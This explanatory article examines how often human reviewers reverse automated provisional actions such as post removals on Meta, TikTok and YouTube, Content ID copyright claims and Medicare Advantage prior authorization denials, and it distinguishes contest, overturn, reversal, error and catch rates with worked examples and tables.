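# Provisional AI actions and how often human reviewers reverse them

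## Acting first and being reviewed later

Many automated systems take provisional actions, meaning that they act at once and a person may later review and undo the result. For example, a social network's software may take down a post, a bank's software may stop a payment, or an AI coding agent may change a file. With ask-first approval, by contrast, the system waits for a person to approve an action before carrying it out. If people seldom undo a system's provisional actions, the system may seldom be wrong, but it may also be that few people complain or that reviewers miss errors.

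In October 2020, for example, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image about the signs of breast cancer as part of the "Pink October" awareness campaign. It included eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort images into categories) detected nudity and removed the post without human involvement. Facebook, which owns Instagram and is now called Meta, allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness, but the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese on the image.

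The user appealed to Facebook, but the post stayed down. Facebook was short of reviewers during the pandemic and had said that not every appeal would reach a human. The user then turned to the Oversight Board, which the company established to rule on its moderation decisions. The Board took up the case on 1 December 2020, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Within days Facebook, which had learned of the error only because the Board raised it, restored the post and called the removal an error.

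Facebook then argued that the Oversight Board should drop the case because nothing remained in dispute. The Board refused, and held in its January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, that the harm was irreversible because the post had been missing for the whole campaign month. Even when a person completely undoes a provisional action, some of its effects can remain.

### Where acting first sits on the scale of automation

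Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between a human and a computer. At level one, the human does the whole job. A few levels up, the computer works out the options and recommends one. At level five, it carries out its chosen action if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human time to stop the action before going ahead. At level seven, the computer acts and then tells the human what it did, and at level eight it tells the human only on request. At level ten, the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

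Level five requires approval before an action is taken, and provisional actions begin at level seven. Level six falls between the two because the action follows a waiting period but needs nobody's consent.

Provisional action is a form of what aviation specialists call management by exception, in which the automation acts by itself and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. Under the alternative, management by consent, the automation may act only once the pilot agrees. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report with guidelines for designers, treated the pilot's role as a continuum between control and management.

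The comparison with the cockpit is imperfect because a pilot watches the instruments, suffers the consequences of a mistake and has the controls within reach, whereas in the Brazilian case different people filled these roles. The user knew that the post was gone and had a notice stating that it broke Instagram's guidelines, but could not restore it. Facebook's employees could have restored it but did not know that anything was wrong.

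Critics have also objected that a scale with a single dimension treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. When people can easily and reliably undo a system's actions, for example, the system acts at full speed and they still keep much of their control over the outcome.

Decisions lower on the scale, where a person reviews the case before the system acts, can also be wrong. Meta's *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (2026) discusses an Instagram video in which a woman described the side effects of medicines she took while pregnant and mentioned receiving fentanyl during labour. Software flagged the video, and Meta removed it only after a person had reviewed it. The user appealed, and a second human reviewer upheld the removal. Meta decided that the removal was wrong after the Oversight Board drew its attention to the case.

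### Why designers let systems act first

Waiting for human review can do harm, and for some material the harm is severe. The Oversight Board criticised Facebook's reliance on automation but accepted that software may need to remove child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent before any person has looked at them, because leaving them up does immediate and irreparable harm. Reviewers are also few, and a platform that required a person to approve every removal in advance would need enough staff for its busiest day.

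After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and Israel's military response, violent images surged on Meta's platforms. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta responded by lowering the confidence score at which its classifiers automatically removed posts from Israel and Gaza. This made Meta less likely to miss violating posts when human reviewers were scarce, but more likely to remove posts that broke no rule. One post it removed was a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Software also rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen after the Board selected the case. The lower thresholds were still in force on 11 December.

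The speed of review also matters, because a wrong action keeps doing harm until it is reversed. The Board handled this case under a new fast procedure, and PBS reported that the ruling took 12 days instead of the usual 90.

Another argument for acting first applies to AI agents, which operate other software on a user's behalf. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) contrasted "pre-facto validation", in which a person checks the code or command that a language model proposes, with "post-facto validation", in which the person checks what happened after it ran. They argued that the second check is much easier in many cases. Code is hard to read, whereas a user can often see at a glance whether a folder now holds the right files.

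The argument depends on being able to undo the AI's actions, and Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this has requirements and limits. The system must keep earlier versions of whatever it changes, which uses memory and computing, though it can save one checkpoint for a group of actions instead of one for every step. It also needs enough access to reverse its changes. A program with full control of a database can roll it back, but one that works through someone's email account may have to copy each message before deleting it. Some things cannot be undone, such as an email sent some time ago. For these, the fallback is "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can do, for instance by letting it read email but not send any.

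European regulators put more emphasis on intervening before the action. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes the period in which an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect as the critical window for preventing harm. Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden. Asking for approval first delays every action, including the correct ones, while acting first avoids that delay but puts the burden on the people whose cases went wrong until someone notices.

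Designers can switch part of a system's work between acting first and asking for approval first. In July 2021 Meta improved its software's ability to recognise breast cancer context from text. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, over 30 days in February and March 2023 the change sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed. For those items, Meta had replaced provisional action with something close to ask-first approval.

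### Three routes to reversal

A reviewer may consider reversing a provisional action because the affected person complains, as the Brazilian user did. People complain only if they notice the action, know they can appeal and think an appeal is worth the trouble, so complaints reveal an unrepresentative sample of the errors.

Under scheduled review, a timetable or sampling rule sends actions to a reviewer whether or not anyone objects. In the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook continuously review a statistically representative sample of its automated removals, reverse the mistakes and learn from them. It also asked the company to publish the proportion of automated removals that human reviewers later reversed. Four years later, the Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concluded that Meta had not addressed the recommendation on sampling. That decision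 concerned fifteen breast cancer posts from October and November 2024, all of which Meta had removed and then restored once the Board raised them. Meta had also declined to guarantee human review of appeals over nudity, replying that reviewers do look at them except when it has "capacity constraints".

The remaining route is mass reversal, in which an auditor, a regulator or a court finds a fault in the rule or the software and undoes many actions at once, including actions that nobody had contested. For example, a court that finds a method of calculation unlawful can void every debt calculated with it. These reversals may come years after the actions, so a system's reversal rate can be very low until the judgment.

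A single complaint can also affect other posts. When Meta restored the Al-Shifa video, it added a copy to a bank of videos that its software matches against new posts, so that identical copies would stay up behind the same warning screen.

### Five rates

Published figures on reversals often mix up quantities that can differ by a factor of a hundred. Five definitions keep them apart.

- The contest rate is the share of all actions that someone challenges.
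- The overturn rate is the share of challenged actions that are reversed.
- The reversal rate is the share of all actions that are reversed, whether or not anyone challenged them.
- The error rate is the share of all actions that were wrong by the standard the system was meant to apply.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer recognises and stops or reverses.

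Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users challenge 10,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 5,000 of those and no others. The contest rate is 1%, the overturn rate is 50% and the reversal rate is 0.5%. A critic could truthfully report that half of all appeals succeed, and the company that 99.5% of its removals stand, but neither figure is the error rate.

The error rate is the hardest of the five to measure, partly because it needs a standard that gives a definite answer. Meta's rules banned videos with visible internal organs outside a medical setting, and the company could not tell for certain whether the Al-Shifa video showed any.

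Reviewers can have a low catch rate even when several of them look at a case. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety* covers two videos, one from India and one from Brazil, that women filmed to expose sexual harassment on buses. Human reviewers removed both after users reported them, and policy specialists took part in the Indian case. The people who posted the videos appealed and lost. After the Board selected the cases, Meta found that both removals were wrong.

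### How the rates fit together

Three quantities determine how many reversals a system produces, so long as reviewers never undo a correct action:

reversal rate = error rate × share reviewed × catch rate

Some fraction of all actions is wrong, some fraction of the wrong actions reaches a reviewer, and the reviewer recognises some fraction of those as wrong. The second fraction equals the share of all actions reviewed only if right and wrong actions are equally likely to be reviewed, which complaints do not ensure. It also differs from the contest rate, because scheduled reviews add cases that nobody challenged, and software can reject an appeal without a reviewer seeing it, as in the Al-Shifa case.

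Now take two imaginary systems, each of which carries out a million actions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong actions | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Share reviewed | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong actions that reach a reviewer | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 60% |
| Reversals | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Reversal rate | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Errors left standing | 48,500 | 3,500 |

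The two systems look equal if judged only by the number of reversals, but A leaves almost fourteen times as many errors in place. Of these errors, 45,000 never reached a reviewer, and reviewers let the other 3,500 through. A random sample would quickly show the difference, because careful auditors who re-examined 1,000 actions from each system would expect to find about 50 errors in A and 5 in B.

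Wrongful reversals can also inflate the reversal rate. Reviewers of system B look at 497,500 correct actions. If they mistakenly undid 0.3% of them, they would add about 1,500 reversals and double the reversal rate without correcting any more errors.

Human behaviour affects both the share reviewed and the catch rate. The default effect is people's tendency to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing. It favours the provisional action, which stands unless the affected person acts. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it, lowers the catch rate by making reviewers less likely to override the system's output with a different one. Billings described a related pattern in aviation, where incident reports suggested that, after long periods of dependable service, pilots had come to rely on backup warning devices as their main source of alerts.

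In the extreme case, reviewers rubber-stamp the actions, approving nearly everything without examining it, and so would not catch an error. The EDPS similarly distinguishes oversight that improves decisions from oversight that is a procedural formality. If the reviewers of system A rubber-stamped every action, its reversal rate would fall from 0.15% to zero, and all 50,000 errors would stand. A system that made no errors would also have a reversal rate of zero. Telling the two apart requires giving the reviewers known errors to catch or rechecking a sample of the actions.

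## Content moderation: removed posts, suspended accounts and copyright claims

Social media companies publish more about reversals than most operators of automated systems, largely because European law requires them to. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which began to apply to the largest platforms in the European Union in August 2023, gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove or hide a post or suspend an account. Platforms must report how many users complain and how the complaints end. They must also publish the error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

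### From removal to outside review

Software often makes the first decision. When a classifier flags a post as probably breaking a rule, the platform removes the post, shows it to fewer people or suspends the account that posted it. The platform must send the user a statement of reasons, which includes the type of restriction, the grounds for it and the facts of the case, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A copy without personal data goes into a public database.

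Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Under the DSA, the platform cannot decide a complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Instagram's median complaint took 0.2 hours, or about 12 minutes, in the second half of 2025, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of eight platforms' own reports. The platforms do not state in those reports whether a person or an algorithm reviewed the complaints.

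If the complaint fails, the user can take it to an out-of-court dispute body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies. All of them are free for users, and the platform pays the costs whether it wins or loses. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision, and the user can still go to court.

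In one case that went through these steps, Facebook removed a photo by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes, even though both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. In December 2025 the photographer submitted a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body based in Ireland, which describes the case in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. The body disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

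### How many decisions users contest

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The 30% is an overturn rate. The Commission gave no contest rate or reversal rate because it did not compare these figures with the total number of decisions.

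The public database is a poor source for that total. In early September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. Most of the 3.8 billion have little to do with social media. According to Maynard, a blogger who analyses the filings, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of all statements, and nearly all of its statements concern product listings it has removed. The 180 days also fall after the two years that the Commission's appeal figures cover.

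A narrower comparison works better. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630 million statements of reasons from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025. The Danish study covers the same platforms and months.

| Platform | Complaints per month | Fully or partly reversed | Median handling time |
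|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 40% | 0.2 hours |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 69% | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 12% | 11 hours |

The platforms received about 31.7 million of these complaints over six months, so roughly 5% of decisions were contested. Together, the platforms reversed 12.6 million decisions, which is about 40% of those contested and about 2% of all decisions.

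All three results are approximate. Some complaints come from people who reported a post that the platform left up, and those decisions produce no statement of reasons. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms. YouTube's row is the least certain. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counted about 7 million YouTube complaints in the half-year, with 9.6% reversed, whereas the Danish figures imply 400,000, with 27% reversed. Using Maynard's count would raise the contest rate to about 6% and leave the reversal rate close to 2%.

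The records are too inconsistent to repeat the calculation for automated decisions alone. Earlier research that Trujillo and colleagues review found that X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but entered the corresponding decisions in the database as not fully automated.

The differences between platforms are hard to interpret as differences in accuracy. X's 6% reversal rate is low mainly because three out of four complaints never reached a decision. Among the complaints X did decide, the share reversed would be closer to a quarter. TikTok received 64 times as many complaints per user as Snapchat, and the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati could not tell from the reports why. It also cautions that an unclear complaints procedure can keep the number of complaints down.

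In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Reporting illegal content is to take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If complaining also becomes easier, users should contest a larger share of Meta's decisions even if the quality of those decisions doesn't change. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), Stroebele Romero argues that wrongful account suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

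### TikTok's accuracy and its overturn rate

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically, and Social Media Today reports that it had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

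An error rate of 2.4% can be consistent with an overturn rate of 46% because the first is a share of all decisions and the second is a share of complaints. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions and 24 are wrong. If half of the people affected by those 24 complain, along with 14 of those affected by the other 976, the platform receives 26 complaints. If it judges them all correctly, it reverses 12, or 46%. People who know they broke a rule have less reason to complain, so errors make up a much larger share of complaints than of decisions.

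The Danish study reports about 293,000 TikTok moderation decisions per million users per month, which comes to about 313 million decisions over the half-year for 178 million users. More than half of TikTok's interventions restrict how widely a post is shown, so removals are a minority. Users filed about 15.1 million complaints, a contest rate of 4.8%, and TikTok reversed about 6.9 million decisions, or 2.2% of the total.

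If 2.4% of all those decisions were wrong, there were about 7.5 million errors, and TikTok corrected more than 90% of them after complaints. That share is hard to believe, given how many people never complain. One possible explanation is that TikTok's human decisions, or its decisions to restrict a post, are less accurate than its automated removals. Its reviewers may also have reversed some correct decisions. Or TikTok may count an automated decision as correct unless someone appeals and wins, in which case the accuracy figure is just 100% minus the reversal rate, and uncontested errors count as correct decisions. The phrase "confirmed as correct" leaves unclear who confirmed the decisions.

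TikTok's worldwide figures suggest a higher error rate. From October to December 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million of them through automated detection, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstatements equal 4.8% of the removals, so if reviewers reversed only wrong removals, at least about that share was wrong. This does not directly contradict the European figure, because it covers other countries and includes removals by people, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

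TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025, with an accuracy of 99.2%. The total for the next six months was 112 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the later one was the first to include comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The new mix of content may also explain some of the fall in accuracy.

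### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

Meta publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of all removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) puts precision for that quarter above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta summarizes this as about one mistaken removal in ten.

Meta also presents the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure and the one-in-ten figure can both be true, because the lower one is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, and Meta took no action on almost all of them. The one-in-ten figure is the relevant one for someone whose post has been removed.

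Meta measured precision itself, and such measurements depend on how reviewers label a sample of posts. In the same quarter, Meta found more nudity on both platforms than before and attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected labelling. A change in training could presumably change the precision figure too, even if the software stayed the same.

In the second half of 2025, Meta fully or partly reversed about 325,000 decisions a month on Facebook in Europe after complaints, and about 565,000 on Instagram. Its overturn rates of 30% and 40% are roughly three times the error rates implied by its precision figures. This would be expected if people are more likely to complain about mistakes, although the complaints also cover suspended accounts and other measures besides removals.

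Many errors can also occur at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company's rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025 except for a "very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives (posts wrongly treated as violations). A quarterly average hides such an episode almost completely, and so would a random sample of removals taken a week later.

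Over the next few years, Meta plans to rely less on human reviewers by giving language models the work that is easiest to automate and keeping people for the most sensitive and difficult cases. In one test, its newest models did better than its existing automation and human reviewers combined at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

### YouTube's turn to automation in 2020

When the pandemic closed review offices in March 2020, YouTube let its software remove many more videos without human review. That August, it said it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and had chosen the second, especially for violent extremism and content that could endanger children. Because it expected mistakes, it mostly didn't issue strikes (penalties that can end in the loss of a channel) for videos nobody had reviewed.

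YouTube's own enforcement figures for the quarters before and after the change, rounded, were as follows.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Contest rate | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reversal rate | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The overturn rate doubled, which is strong evidence that a larger share of the removals were wrong. The contest rate, the share of removals that users appealed, hardly changed, so by that measure alone the software seemed to be doing about as well as the people it replaced. YouTube could still have reported that 98.6% of its removals stood. It brought back more human reviewers later that year.

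### What outside reviewers find

In all these figures, the platform is reviewing its own decisions. Out-of-court bodies offer a second opinion, and the fullest data come from Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It checks whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, with reference to human rights. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes and accepted about 12,400 as eligible.

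The centre has to see the post to answer that question, but in most cases the platforms did not send it. If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of its decisions. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them (59%).

| Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe | Number | Against the platform |
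|---|---|---|
| Removed posts, content reviewed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts, content reviewed | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Posts left up, content reviewed | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| All decisions with content reviewed | 2,907 | 59% |
| All decisions, defaults included | 10,285 | 88% |

In the last row, platforms lose 88% of the time if default decisions count as losses, although in most of those cases nobody outside the company had looked at the post. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of all out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025, and wondered whether only the strongest cases got this far or whether platforms were too lenient with themselves. Missing evidence may be the simpler explanation. The European Commission reported that 52% of closed cases were overturned in the first half of 2025, which is equally hard to interpret without knowing how many were defaults.

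Most of the cases behind the 59% concern posts that a platform had left up. More than 1,000 of these cases came from three civil society groups that report hate speech, and the centre sided with these groups 68% of the time. The first two rows of the table, which cover removed posts and suspended accounts, are more relevant to provisional actions. In those cases, taken together, the reviewers disagreed with the platform about half the time.

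The 35% figure for suspensions is based on very little evidence. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension cases. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the post, or sent only the text of the user's profile. If platforms were more willing to send content when their decision was easy to defend, the 35% would understate their mistakes, but outsiders cannot check this.

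A decision against the platform does not necessarily reverse its action either. TikTok told Appeals Centre Europe that it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user, whose account it had suspended for hate speech over a post that the centre found degraded nobody. But of the more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms have acted on, and it still lacks consistent data on the rest of its caseload. Its overturn rate therefore measures how often it disagrees with platforms. The number of actions that platforms have undone is unknown and probably much smaller than the number the centre has overturned. Users also wait an average of 65 days for a decision.

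Platforms, for their part, complain that free disputes encourage users to file too many. Sullivan and colleagues, whose organisation runs a working group of platforms on these disputes, trace the design of the dispute system to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec. In a game that imitated content moderation, an outside dispute body made the provider's decisions more accurate. But the body's decisions in the game were binding, and complainants paid a noticeable fee that they got back only if they won. The final law made decisions non-binding and the fee optional and small. Competition then removed the fee, since users can choose their dispute body and have no reason to choose one that charges. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never collected it.

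A fee would probably discourage weak cases and so raise the overturn rate. It would also discourage some people with good cases, and the experiment cannot show how the two effects compare under the current rules. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, commissioned from outside experts and published in November 2026, lists fees among five problem areas. Two of the others, the exchange of case information and the carrying out of decisions, are more serious for anyone trying to learn error rates from these disputes.

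### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system handles copyright differently, in that the copyright owner who benefits from an automated claim also rules on the first objection to it. Owners such as record companies and film studios give YouTube reference copies of their works. Software compares every upload with these copies and makes a claim on the owner's behalf when it finds a match. Depending on what the owner has chosen, the claim blocks the video, sends its advertising revenue to the owner or only collects viewing statistics.

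An uploader who disagrees with a claim can file a dispute, which goes to the claimant. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or demand the video's removal under copyright law. If the claimant doesn't respond in that time, the claim expires, whereas an undisputed claim stays in place. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can usually appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to release it or file a formal removal request. A valid request brings a copyright strike against the channel, and three strikes can close it.

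Content ID also protects revenue during a dispute. When an uploader disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds the video's revenue from the first day of the claim and later pays it to whoever prevails. This doesn't help a blocked video, which permanently loses the audience it would have had during the weeks of the dispute.

YouTube's first copyright transparency report, which covered the first half of 2021, recorded about 722 million Content ID claims, more than 99% of them automated. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million claims (0.5%) and won 60% of those disputes. The 2.2 million successful disputes were 0.3% of all claims. The system has since grown, with more than two billion claims in 2024.

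In 2024 uploaders disputed automated copyright claims less often than manual ones. The software may be more accurate than people, but owners make manual claims on videos that the software missed, such as those with short or altered excerpts, where claims are more open to dispute. Whether uploaders dispute a claim also depends on what they could lose. Those who earn nothing from a video lose nothing when someone else collects its advertising revenue, and those who depend on a channel may accept a doubtful claim rather than risk a strike.

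An uploader wins a dispute if the claimant does not respond, so a successful dispute is not clear evidence that the claim was mistaken. What counts as an error also depends on whether claims are judged by the match or by copyright law. The software is meant to detect whether a video contains a protected recording. Even when it does so correctly, the claim can be unjustified because the uploader has a licence or the law permits the use as quotation or parody. Such a claim will stand unless the uploader knows enough about copyright to dispute it.

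## Health insurance denials in the United States

A health insurer's refusal to cover a treatment also stands unless someone contests it, and the person with the most reason to do so is often ill. The most detailed figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more money when it covers less care.

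### From request to appeal

Under prior authorization, an insurer pays for certain treatments only if it has approved them in advance. A doctor or hospital submits a request with the patient's records, which the insurer approves in full, approves in part or denies. The doctor must ask first, but a denial issued by software is itself a provisional action.

Insurers can use software to approve routine requests, flag doubtful ones for a clinician, or forecast how long a patient will need care. After treatment, software can compare a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flag the bill for denial. Large insurers have told Senate investigators that only people issue final denials, so the dispute is mostly about how closely those people review the software's output.

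To appeal a denial, a Medicare Advantage member first asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent review entity, an outside organisation that works for the government. After that, the member can appeal to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. Members whose insurer is ending coverage of a nursing facility stay have a separate, faster appeal to an outside reviewer. The overturn rates below come from the first level, the insurer's own reconsideration.

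### How many denials insurers reverse

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Approving 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions, for example, counts as a partial denial. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

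If each denial counts as a provisional action, the contest rate (the share of denials appealed) is 11.5%, and the overturn rate (the share of appealed denials reversed) is 80.7%. Multiplying the two gives a reversal rate of about 9% of all denials, or some 380,000. Another 3.6 million denials were never appealed, and the data cannot show how many of those were wrong.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, reverses a far smaller share of its denials. In 2022, the last year with comparable appeals data, it denied 27.6% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 6.4% of those denials and won 28.7% of the appeals, so it reversed just under 2% of its denials. But traditional Medicare required prior authorization only for a short list of services, many of which it had identified as prone to unnecessary use. Its lower reversal rate could therefore reflect either more accurate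 reviewers or requests that were easier to refuse correctly.

Insurers differ a good deal, partly because some require requests more often than others. The last column of this table is the product of the previous two columns.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
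| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth denied three times the share of requests that Elevance did, yet members of the two insurers were about equally likely to receive a denial. Centene stood out on both measures, and it also reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, the highest share of any large insurer. Kaiser Permanente, which mostly runs its own hospitals, reversed the lowest share of appealed denials, 51%, and its members appealed the lowest share of denials, 1.6%. CVS Health members appealed the highest share, 19.9%.

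For 2025 there is a second set of figures. A new federal rule made insurers in several programmes post their own prior authorization statistics by the end of March 2026, and KFF gathered them from the largest insurers' websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives these overturn rates:

| Type of insurance, 2025 | Average overturn rate | Range among large insurers |
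|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | 40% (Kaiser Permanente) to over 90% (Centene) |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) | 47% | 22% (CVS Health) to 81% (UnitedHealth) |
| Marketplace plans (bought individually under the Affordable Care Act) | 43% | 16% (Health Care Service Corporation) to 54% (Centene) |

The Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 (81%) and 2025 (67%) are not comparable. The 2024 figure pools counts that insurers had to report to the government. The 2025 figure covers six insurers with 69% of members and leaves out urgent requests. It is KFF's average of the insurers' percentages, weighted by membership, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. An insurer with many members and few appeals, as Kaiser was in 2024, hardly affects a pooled rate but can lower a membership-weighted average considerably. Nobody can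 calculate a pooled rate for 2025 without the number of appeals.

### Denials of care after a hospital stay

National totals also mix cheap services with expensive ones. The inspector general of the federal health department, HHS OIG, looked separately at three kinds of facility that care for patients after a hospital stay. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, inpatient rehabilitation facilities give intensive therapy after a stroke or similar illness, and skilled nursing facilities provide daily nursing or therapy during recovery. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) reports that HHS OIG used prior authorization data for June 2024 from 19 companies with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

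KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares the results and includes what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023. The reversal rate in the last column is the contest rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

| Facility | Payment per stay | Requests denied | Contest rate | Overturn rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
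| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The 95% reversal rate drew most of the attention. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the HHS inspector general took this as a sign that insurers had at first refused some patients necessary care, and raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, reversed 99.7% of appealed skilled nursing denials. Even so, 83% of all skilled nursing denials stood, close to the 87% for the other two kinds of facility.

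Insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Insurers denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a statement by an association of care providers, some insurers argued that these residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional nursing or outpatient therapy there. Some of the denials therefore reflect a disagreement about how much care a patient needs.

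Appeals over skilled nursing took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. Patients often spend that time in a hospital bed. A successful appeal gets the patient into the facility but cannot make up for the week of rehabilitation missed while waiting.

None of these data separate denials involving AI from other denials. KFF's 2024 figures are totals for each insurance contract. HHS OIG could tell which contractor had handled a request but did not report what tools the contractor used. The overturn rates are therefore evidence about insurers' denials in general, and only indirectly about software.

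### Missing paperwork and other reasons to reverse

The insurers' trade group, AHIP, replied that the inspector general had ignored the reasons for the denials. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports AHIP's claim that many reversals follow when a doctor's office sends information missing from the first request. In such cases, both the denial and the later approval may have been correct. KFF also accepts missing information as a possible explanation for high overturn rates.

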